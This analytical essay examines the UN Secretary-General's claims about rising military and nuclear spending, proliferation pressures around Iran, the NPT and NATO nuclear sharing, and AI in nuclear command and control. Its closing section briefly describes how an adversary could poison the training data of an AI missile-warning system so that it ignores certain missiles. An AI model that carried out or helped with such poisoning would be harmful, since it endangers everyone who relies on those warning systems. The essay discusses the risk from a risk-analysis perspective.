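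The ratio for 2025 is much higher. The same donors gave $174.3 billion in aid that year, according to preliminary figures (OECD, 2026), down 23.1 per cent in real terms and the largest annual fall on record. Dividing $2,887 billion by $174.3 billion gives 16.6, so Guterres could have made a stronger comparison with newer data.

Most of the change in the ratio came from cuts to aid. If donors had given as much in 2025 as in 2024 (now revised to $215.1 billion), the ratio would have been only 13.4. The United States made by far the largest cut, reducing its aid by 56.9 per cent, but its military spending also fell that year, so the money did not simply move from aid to the military. The trade-off is clearer in Britain, where the government has been cutting aid to pay for a planned military expansion, although its military spending fell by 2 per cent in 2025.

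The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) lists pressure to spend more on defence as one of several reasons for the aid cuts, and projects that aid will fall by another 6.9 per cent in 2026. Even if military spending stayed flat, that fall would bring the ratio of military spending to aid to about 18.

### The projection for 2035

The United Nations report projects that annual military spending could reach between $4.7 trillion and $6.6 trillion by 2035, in 2023 prices. UN staff assumed that spending outside NATO would keep growing at 4.3 per cent a year, its average for 2020 to 2024. They then added NATO spending at three different shares of GDP:

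| Assumption | World spending in 2035 |
|---|---|
| World spending grows by 4.7% a year, the recent average | $4.4 trillion |
| NATO members spend 3% of GDP | $4.7 trillion |
| NATO members spend 4% of GDP | $5.7 trillion |
| NATO members spend 5% of GDP | $6.6 trillion |

The report describes these scenarios as illustrative, not as precise forecasts. The United Nations press release was worded less carefully, stating that spending "is projected to reach $6.6 trillion by 2035" without giving the lower figures in the same sentence.

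The highest figure is probably too high even if every NATO member meets its spending commitment. In June 2025 the allies agreed on a target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, but only 3.5 per cent has to go on core military spending. The other 1.5 per cent can cover measures such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies, much of which falls outside SIPRI's definition. At 3.5 per cent, the UN's method gives about $5.2 trillion, halfway between its results for 3 and 4 per cent.

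That would still be a very large increase, and it depends on growth outside NATO continuing at its recent pace for another decade. A debt crisis or the end of a war could slow that growth, and a new war could speed it up. If world spending instead grew at 2.9 per cent a year, its 2025 rate, it would reach about $3.8 trillion in 2035, in 2025 prices.

### Spending on nuclear weapons

Only a small part of the total is spent on nuclear weapons. *Premeditated* (2026), by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on them in 2025, about 4.1 per cent of SIPRI's world total of $2,887 billion.

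| Country | Nuclear spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Change from 2024 | Share of its military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | +22% | 7% |
| China | 13.5 | +7% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | +17% | 14% |
| Russia | 9.5 | +6% | 5% |
| France | 7.7 | +8% | 11% |
| India | 2.8 | +12% | 3% |
| Pakistan | 1.5 | +18% | 10% |
| Israel | 1.2 | +2% | 3% |
| North Korea | 0.7 | +4% | 6% |

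ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons, but it explains its methods, and some of its choices make the total lower. For example, it leaves out France's Rafale aircraft because they also have conventional roles. Its figures for secretive governments are weaker. ICAN has no reliable data on Chinese nuclear spending, so it assumes 4 per cent of China's military budget, based on estimates from 2011 and 2020. It uses similar fixed shares for Pakistan and North Korea, and applies one to an adjusted budget for Israel.

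This method cannot detect a change in a government's priorities. China has built hundreds of missile silos since the first of those estimates, yet ICAN's figure for China rises only as fast as the country's military budget. If China spent 8 per cent of that budget on nuclear weapons, the world total would be about $132 billion. That would still be less than 5 per cent of all military spending, so the uncertainty affects the estimate for China more than the global share.

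ICAN's total for nuclear weapons spending rose by 19 per cent in a year, much faster than military spending as a whole, even after allowing for inflation. The United States accounted for $12.4 billion of the $16.8 billion increase, and its replacement programmes for missiles, submarines and bombers will get more expensive. ICAN cites a projection by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's independent budget analysts, that US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year.

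### Does military spending increase nuclear danger?

In his speech, Guterres mentioned military spending immediately before the rise in warheads, but the two do not reliably go together. In 2025, total US military spending fell while US nuclear spending rose by more than a fifth. Germany spends more on its military than either Britain or France and has no nuclear weapons of its own. North Korea's arsenal grew by the largest percentage of any that year, at an estimated cost of less than a billion dollars. SIPRI's world total doesn't include North Korea. Guterres therefore needs an argument that military spending helps cause nuclear danger.

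Guterres's report attributes rising military spending partly to arms races. Advanced weapons take from several years to more than a decade to develop, so planners have to prepare for what a rival might have by then. The rival's planners do the same, and each side's preparations lead the other to spend more. The report cites research finding that military budgets in East and South-East Asia tend to rise together. It also argues that governments can misread a build-up meant to deter them, and that arms companies lobby for purchases beyond what security requires.

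But the report also concedes that security concerns are the most consistent influence on military spending. This weakens its observation that the world has become less secure while budgets have grown, because governments also spend more when they feel threatened. European budgets jumped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain increased its spending in response to that war and to doubts about American support for NATO, according to the IFS, a British public finance institute. The 1990s also fit this explanation, as world military spending fell by almost 30 per cent between 1991 and 1998, after the Cold War rivalry had ended. The report attributes those cuts mainly to deficit reduction, not to arms control agreements.

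Cause and effect can run in both directions within one rivalry. The arms race argument is most convincing for the United States and China, where each government plans its forces with the other in mind. It is much less convincing for Ukraine, which would hardly be safer today with a smaller army. A larger budget may improve security, but corruption, poor training or the wrong weapons can waste it, and a rival's response can cancel out some of what it buys. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, therefore goes too far in arguing that a US defence budget rising to $1 trillion by 2029 would "certainly help" to protect national security.

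Conventional spending may also make nuclear weapons less important, because a country that can stop an invasion with ordinary forces has less need to threaten nuclear war. In the 1950s NATO relied heavily on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than matching the Soviet army. South Korea is investing in missile defences, pre-emptive strike weapons and retaliatory forces, all without nuclear warheads, to deter a nuclear-armed North Korea. But it also has American nuclear protection, so its own forces are not a complete substitute. A North Korean leader who feared a pre-emptive strike might also launch early in a crisis.

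The same spending can make a weaker rival more dependent on nuclear weapons. India's military budget is nearly eight times Pakistan's, and Pakistan has long seen its nuclear weapons as a way to offset India's larger conventional forces. ICAN estimates that Pakistan spends about 10 per cent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, compared with 3 per cent for India. More Indian tanks and aircraft probably increase Pakistan's need for nuclear weapons, even if they reduce India's.

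So far, there is little sign that higher budgets are reducing overall reliance on nuclear weapons. SIPRI found that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals, several were changing their nuclear doctrines, and arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons with allies were becoming more prominent. France ordered more warheads during Europe's conventional build-up, and the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection helped motivate both. This doesn't disprove the argument that stronger conventional forces reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, since new units take years to train and equip, and governments might have turned to nuclear weapons even more without them. The argument will look considerably weaker if European armies become much stronger by 2035 and their governments still want as much nuclear protection as they do now.

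## Which governments are considering nuclear weapons

Guterres said that some governments were "openly mulling" acquiring nuclear weapons, but he named none. In June 2026 Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, said that "influential voices, including some world leaders" were advocating nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. A government can build its own weapon, keep the ability to build one quickly, host an ally's weapons, or rely on extended deterrence, which is an ally's promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. Most of the public debate is about the last three policies, and the NPT treats the four very differently.

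| Policy | Position under the NPT for non-nuclear members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building a weapon | Article II bans it | No member openly; North Korea tested after announcing its withdrawal |
| Keeping the ability to build one | Legal if the work is peaceful and under safeguards | Japan; Iran, which is in breach of its safeguards agreement |
| Hosting an ally's weapons | In dispute | Germany, Italy, Belarus |
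| Relying on extended deterrence | Legal | South Korea, Japan, Poland |

### Talk of building a bomb

No non-nuclear member of the treaty has announced a decision to build nuclear weapons, but some leaders have said their countries might do so under certain conditions. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS in March 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. He repeated the point to Fox News in September 2023.

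In January 2023 South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that if the North Korean threat grew, his country might build its own nuclear weapons or ask the United States to station some there. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has also said that the country will keep to the treaty. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans supported the country having its own nuclear weapons, compared with about a third of the South Korean officials, academics and other specialists surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024.

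Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons, but he did not announce a programme. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government responded by restating its policy against them.

Guterres's phrase is fair as a description of remarks like these, but it would be misleading if it suggested that several governments were close to a decision. Yoon's statement is the clearest example of a leader openly considering nuclear weapons, but he had left office a year before Guterres spoke.

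### Keeping the option open

A country can shorten the time it would need to build a bomb without deciding to build one, which specialists call hedging or nuclear latency. This is possible under the treaty because the same plants can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. Japan has tonnes of plutonium from reprocessing spent fuel, all under safeguards. Saudi Arabia wants to enrich uranium, and in November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Having or seeking these capabilities doesn't prove that a government intends to build weapons, though they would save time if it later decided to.

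Iran went much further. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers usually want about 90. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, at which point about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is done. Making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, from natural uranium, but only about two from 60 per cent uranium. (These figures assume that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.)

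According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA puts this stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. This is consistent with the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, which gives about 10.6 (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25). Iran would still have to enrich the material further, turn it into metal and build a working device. Grossi has stressed that the stockpile does not mean Iran has a weapon, and Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

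### What the IAEA found

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mostly for past conduct. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board noted that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Inspectors had concluded that these sites were part of a secret, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran then kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved the items somewhere the IAEA could not trace.

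In 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with inspectors' questions about the undeclared material, and that the agency could not verify that none of it had gone into weapons. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, but it expressed concern that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and eleven abstained.

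Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow, DW reported. It declared the new site, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on the day of the vote. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but never got there because Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### The attacks and the missing uranium

The United States joined the twelve-day war of June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran and the agency then agreed on a process for restoring inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board passed another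 critical resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil tanker route. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that this war damaged nuclear facilities too. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they missed the deadline. By September they were exchanging strikes again.

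Iran's enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where outsiders believe Iran stores uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency also does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the three months before the November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

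Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that granting safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi has repeatedly said there is no technical obstacle. The traffic at Isfahan suggests that people can at least reach the tunnel entrance. Iran has another reason to keep inspectors out, because its enemies would learn from an accurate inventory what their bombs had missed.

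The attacks therefore lowered the risk of an Iranian bomb by wrecking the plants that could have finished the enrichment fastest. But they also raised it by ending the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was trying, and by leaving enough material for several weapons in places that outsiders cannot check.

### The referral to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute requires its board to report any finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The UK government (2026) explained that the board put off making this report several times after June 2025 to give Iran time to change course. On 10 June 2026, the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution noting that Iran had remedied nothing and that inspectors had been unable to verify its enriched uranium for a year. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), also stressed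 that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Support had risen from 19 votes fifteen months earlier, but the board's membership changes every year, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that any government changed its mind.

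Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). He was wrong about the original finding, which the IAEA board made the day before the first attack and which concerned much older activities. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) misdates that finding to June 2026, which makes his argument look stronger than it is. He has a better case on access to the bombed sites, since that dispute began with the bombing, but Iran's safeguards agreement has no exemption for states that come under attack.

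The referral is unlikely to achieve much. After the previous one, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. This time Russia and China joined Iran in saying the referral had no legal basis, and either could veto new measures. Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of the old UN sanctions in September 2025, so the Council has less left to threaten Iran with.

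A negotiated deal is the more promising way to restore inspections, but one was not close by early December. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a broader agreement. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. On 5 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said talks were possible if Washington was serious and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Iran's security chief has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Keeping it would preserve Iran's option of building a bomb, or at least its leverage in negotiations.

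### Leaving the treaty

Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT. On 20 September 2026, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, a member of parliament, submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Nine days later, deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In November, another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster.

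Iran's government had not given notice of withdrawal by early December, and there are signs that it does not intend to. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that more senior officials had ruled withdrawal out, the Egyptian news site Vetogate reported. He thought Iran should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating the matter could be harmful. His reasoning makes sense from Iran's point of view, because Iran is already keeping inspectors away from the sites that matter. Leaving would gain it little in practice and would give Israel and the United States an argument for attacking again.

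A state withdrawing from the treaty under Article X must give every other member and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, but the state itself decides whether they qualify, and the other members cannot block the withdrawal by vote. Iran could make a stronger case than most states because two nuclear-armed states have bombed its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The notice period gives the Security Council time to respond, if its permanent members can agree.

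North Korea showed how badly the treaty's withdrawal clause can work. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Other members have never agreed on whether that was valid.

If Iran left the NPT, its comprehensive safeguards agreement would end too, because it applies only while Iran is a member. The IAEA could then lose its legal basis for inspecting even Bushehr, unless Iran accepted another arrangement. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible after withdrawing for violations it committed as a member, but that principle provides no way to recover missing uranium.

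### Hosting an ally's weapons

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them in peacetime. In a war, some of the host countries' pilots could drop them if the American president approved. NATO calls this nuclear sharing. In March 2025 Poland's then president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station such weapons there too.

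The legal dispute concerns Article I, which bans transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". NATO governments argue that no transfer takes place while American forces keep custody. To address wartime transfers, American officials told allies in the 1960s that the treaty would no longer be binding once a decision to go to war had been made. The US Senate saw this interpretation before it approved the treaty. The Soviet Union knew of it and did not publicly object.

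Critics, including many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, answer that an interpretation worked out among allies cannot bind the treaty's other signatories. They also note that the 1985 review conference linked strict observance of Articles I and II to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances", which leaves little room for a wartime exception. Flatoff and Kimball reported that several Western European governments at the 2026 conference defended their arrangements as compatible with the letter of the treaty.

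Stationing American bombs in allied countries in peacetime is probably legal under the treaty's wording, because it doesn't hand over control of them. The plan for allied pilots to deliver them in wartime is much harder to defend. A German pilot carrying an American bomb to its target would control it in any ordinary sense, and no clause suspends the treaty in war. NATO would argue that the treaty was meant to prevent nuclear war and would already have failed by the time such a flight took off.

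Russia used to be among the most prominent critics of NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. In 2023 Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended the plan by saying the United States had done the same in Europe for decades. SIPRI notes that Russia and Belarus have repeatedly claimed the weapons are there. In December 2025 Russia released a video of its Oreshnik missile operating in Belarus. The missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

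Britain plans to join NATO's scheme by buying 12 American F-35A aircraft to carry American bombs, reversing its 1990s decision to remove nuclear weapons from its air force. Britain is already a nuclear-weapon state, so this would not create a new nuclear power. It still raises the same legal question, because the words "any recipient whatsoever" make no exception for countries that already have the bomb.

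### Europe looks for a second guarantee

In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, shortly before he became Germany's chancellor, said that Germany should discuss with Britain and France whether their nuclear weapons could help protect it. He was responding to doubts that Trump would defend Europe. In March 2026 Macron, while ordering more warheads for France, said he was already talking to Germany and Britain, and that several other European states were interested. SIPRI says these governments want to supplement the American arrangements, not replace them.

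The German debate is about extended deterrence and possibly hosting another country's weapons, neither of which would give Germany a bomb of its own. Germany agreed not to make, possess or control nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification, as well as in the NPT. Macron has insisted that only the French president would decide whether to use French weapons. His guarantee would therefore have the same weakness as the American one, which is that the protector might not risk its own cities to defend an ally. Charles de Gaulle raised this doubt in 1961 when he asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and a Polish leader could now ask France the same question about Warsaw.

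Saudi Arabia may have a similar guarantee. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available under the pact, then denied that it covered nuclear weapons. Such a vague promise could make Saudi Arabia less likely to build a bomb, but it could also make a crisis between Iran and Saudi Arabia harder to predict.

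### Do attacks make the bomb more attractive?

Guterres told the April conference that "the drivers of proliferation are accelerating", as Dawn's *NPT signatories fear 'looming' risk of nuclear arms race* (2026) reported. One driver may be governments' fear that they will be attacked if they lack nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air power helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice, while no country has attacked North Korea since it first tested a weapon.

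The comparison is suggestive, but the cases differ. Ukraine never had full operational control of the Soviet weapons. North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional artillery long before it had a bomb, and it has China as an ally. The Iranian case can also support the opposite conclusion. Iran had no bomb, but it had come close enough for its enemies to fear one. A government might learn from this to build a weapon faster and more secretly, or to stay well short of being able to build one.

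Forgoing nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee safety either. The United Arab Emirates has renounced enrichment and reprocessing, yet Grossi told the IAEA board that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 damaged electrical equipment at its Barakah nuclear power station and forced operators to use diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). Nuclear weapons would not necessarily have prevented this. Iran has fired waves of missiles at nuclear-armed Israel, and in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Nuclear weapons seem better at deterring invasion or the overthrow of a government than at stopping limited attacks. That could still tempt a government that fears for its survival.

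Doubts about American security guarantees probably matter more to South Korea and Poland than Iran's experience does. Neither has reason to fear an American attack, but both have nuclear-armed neighbours and rely on the United States to deter them. If they stopped trusting the American guarantee, they would have to find another protector, accept the risk, or build their own nuclear weapons.

### Why most governments still hold back

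A country developing nuclear weapons is in the most danger before it has a usable one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran lost its main enrichment plants after decades of investment. The risk depends on which countries object. The United States would be unlikely to bomb South Korea, but it could withdraw its protection while the work was under way, and North Korea might be tempted to act before the South finished.

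The cost of the weapons themselves is less of an obstacle for a rich country. ICAN estimates that even North Korea runs its nuclear weapons programme on less than a billion dollars a year. The indirect costs could be much higher. South Korea gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and depends on imported uranium, which suppliers could cut off if it left the NPT. Its economy also relies heavily on exports, which sanctions could disrupt. But sanctions do not always last. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests and lifted most within about three years, largely because it wanted both countries' help. A South Korean government might reasonably expect similar treatment.

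Past predictions of proliferation also give reason for caution. In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, Brazil, Taiwan and others began or explored weapons programmes and stopped. After North Korea's first test in 2006, many commentators expected Japan and South Korea to follow, but twenty years later neither has. The risk of proliferation was probably higher in the early 1960s, before the NPT existed, which weakens the French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot's claim at the April conference that it had never been so high.

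Kennedy's warning was conditional, though, and it did not come true partly because governments worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a secret weapons programme by threatening to reconsider the alliance, and it used similar pressure on Taiwan. The United States would have less leverage over an ally that already expected to lose its protection.

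## How artificial intelligence could make nuclear danger worse

Guterres had stated his last premise, that artificial intelligence and quantum computing compound the nuclear threat, before April 2026. *Secretary-General's Message for 2025* (Guterres, 2025) described the same two technologies as "deepening the dangers", also without explaining how. UN News (2026) connected the April remark with the growing use of AI in military conflicts, though Guterres mentioned no conflict in the speech. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported a slightly more specific remark from September 2025, when he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

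To say that AI compounds the nuclear threat is to say more than that AI is also dangerous. It means that AI makes the existing dangers more likely to end with somebody using a nuclear weapon. The yearly risk is roughly a product of two numbers:

risk of nuclear use ≈ crises and false alarms per year × chance that each one ends in nuclear use

AI could raise the number of false alarms or the chance that leaders act on one, or it could lower one of these while raising the other. Better software, for example, might produce fewer false alarms but make leaders more willing to act on those that remain. Evidence that AI improves warning or that it makes mistakes is therefore not enough to show whether Guterres is right.

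### From sensor to order

Specialists use the abbreviation NC3 for nuclear command, control and communications, which covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States, the response to a missile attack would go roughly like this:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines shortly after launch.
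2. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight, which gives a separate check.
3. Officers at warning centres judge how likely it is that the attack is real.
4. Senior commanders brief the president and present options that planners prepared in advance.
5. The president, who alone can authorise nuclear use, decides and proves his identity with a code.
6. Commanders send a coded order, and launch crews verify it and carry it out.

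A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast could take much less. To launch American land-based missiles before they were hit, the president might have to decide in less than ten minutes.

In India, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI (Saalman, 2026). In China, the Central Military Commission holds that power, and its orders would probably go straight to the launch units.

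AI could enter such a system at several points, and the consequences of a mistake differ greatly between them.

| Where AI could enter | What it could do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict faults and model ageing warheads | The United States has a published strategy for this |
| Early warning | Distinguish missile launches from other sources of heat | American systems are partly automated; China is thought to use AI in radars and warning aircraft or satellites |
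| Intelligence analysis | Find launchers in images and notice unusual activity | Reports of AI in Chinese satellites and Indian aircraft that could support nuclear forces |
| Decision support | Summarise a crisis, then draft or rank options | US Strategic Command plans to use AI to speed up human decisions |
| Launch authority | Order an attack without a person | No government says it allows this |

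Automation in NC3 is much older than modern AI. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reserves the term AI for systems that learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. The nearest thing to automated launch is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. It could pass on launch orders if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act.

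Most of the uses Saalman found are in support functions. American nuclear laboratories use AI to speed up simulations, inspect parts and monitor the stockpile, and have started using OpenAI's models. India seems to use it in manufacturing missiles. Her survey relies on public documents, which are scarce for China and scarcer for India, whose officials refused to discuss the subject with her. It could easily miss a secret use in early warning or targeting. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, states that AI is being integrated into these systems but that the safety frameworks for it are not under way.

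"Support function" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers both software that schedules bomber repairs and software that generals use to determine whether missiles are coming.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Relations between the two countries were very bad, as Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

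Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket engines.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so saying that he alone prevented a war overstates his role. But Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that he is the kind of person people have in mind when they say a human should stay "in the loop".

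It is unclear whether a modern AI system would have made that night safer. Software trained on years of satellite data would probably have recognised sunlight on clouds, and Petrov might never have seen an alarm. But the Soviet warning system was new in 1983 and had produced little data to train on, so a model might have made the same mistake. The outcome would then have depended on whether Petrov still had his reasons for doubt. The four main arguments that AI increases nuclear danger each concern something that helped him or his superiors: time, scepticism, independent data, and confidence that their country could retaliate even if it waited.

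### Less time to decide

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) argues that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. Speakers at a forum of anti-nuclear campaigners in late November made the same point, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026).

In a missile attack, using AI to assess warnings faster seems to give leaders more time to decide, because AI can't make the missile fly faster. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to two, a president who previously had seven minutes to decide would have ten. AI would shorten the time for a decision only if commanders used the saved minutes to act sooner. They might, because the Pentagon describes the purpose of these tools as a "decision advantage", and a government that expects its rival to move quickly has a reason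 to hurry too.

The argument is stronger for a conventional war that might turn nuclear. If AI helps both sides find and strike targets within minutes, a battle could destroy radars or missile bases before leaders have agreed on what to protect. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might hit nuclear facilities and provoke retaliation, and says India "launched such an attack" on Pakistan in 2025. SIPRI's account of those strikes doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so the example shows that governments will take this risk but doesn't show that AI caused the attack.

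Much of the time pressure comes from military plans and would exist without AI. Leaders who plan to launch before an attack arrives have to decide in minutes. A country willing to absorb a first strike and retaliate from its submarines could wait for hours. Kimball implicitly accepts this, since he wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation as well as regulate AI.

### Trusting the machine too much

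Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. RSIS argues that operators under pressure are prone to it because a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion. Kimball adds that AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

Conventional air defence provides evidence of the problem. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the computers of American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles. The batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen, although their crews could have held fire.

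People can also trust machines too little. Petrov did not fully trust his, and an officer with the same attitude might one day dismiss a warning of a real attack. It is hard to know how much to trust a warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a surprise attack has a 1 in 300 chance of happening in any year, that the sensors would certainly detect it, and that serious false alarms happen once every 30 years on average. There would be ten false alarms for every real one, so any given alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance (1 in 11) of being real.

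If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would still rise to only 50 per cent, but officers who had never seen the system fail might treat the next alarm as certain. Whether the system made war less likely would depend on how much their behaviour changed. If leaders would previously have retaliated by mistake in 1 per cent of false alarms, the new system would be more dangerous only if that figure rose above 10 per cent. Undue trust would therefore have to be very strong to cancel out a large gain in accuracy, though it could easily cancel out a small one.

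### False and manipulated data

AI systems learn from examples, and there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train and test a warning system mostly on simulations, missile tests and past false alarms. RSIS points out that a system that performs well in simulations may struggle in real operations. It could also misread an unfamiliar event, as the Soviet satellites did in 1983.

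An enemy could "poison" the data used to train an AI missile-warning system by slipping in corrupted examples, which might teach the system to ignore a certain kind of missile. The damage could go unnoticed until a crisis. Governments isolate warning networks from the outside, which makes such an attack difficult, but isolation and secrecy also make it harder for outsiders to check that a system is sound.

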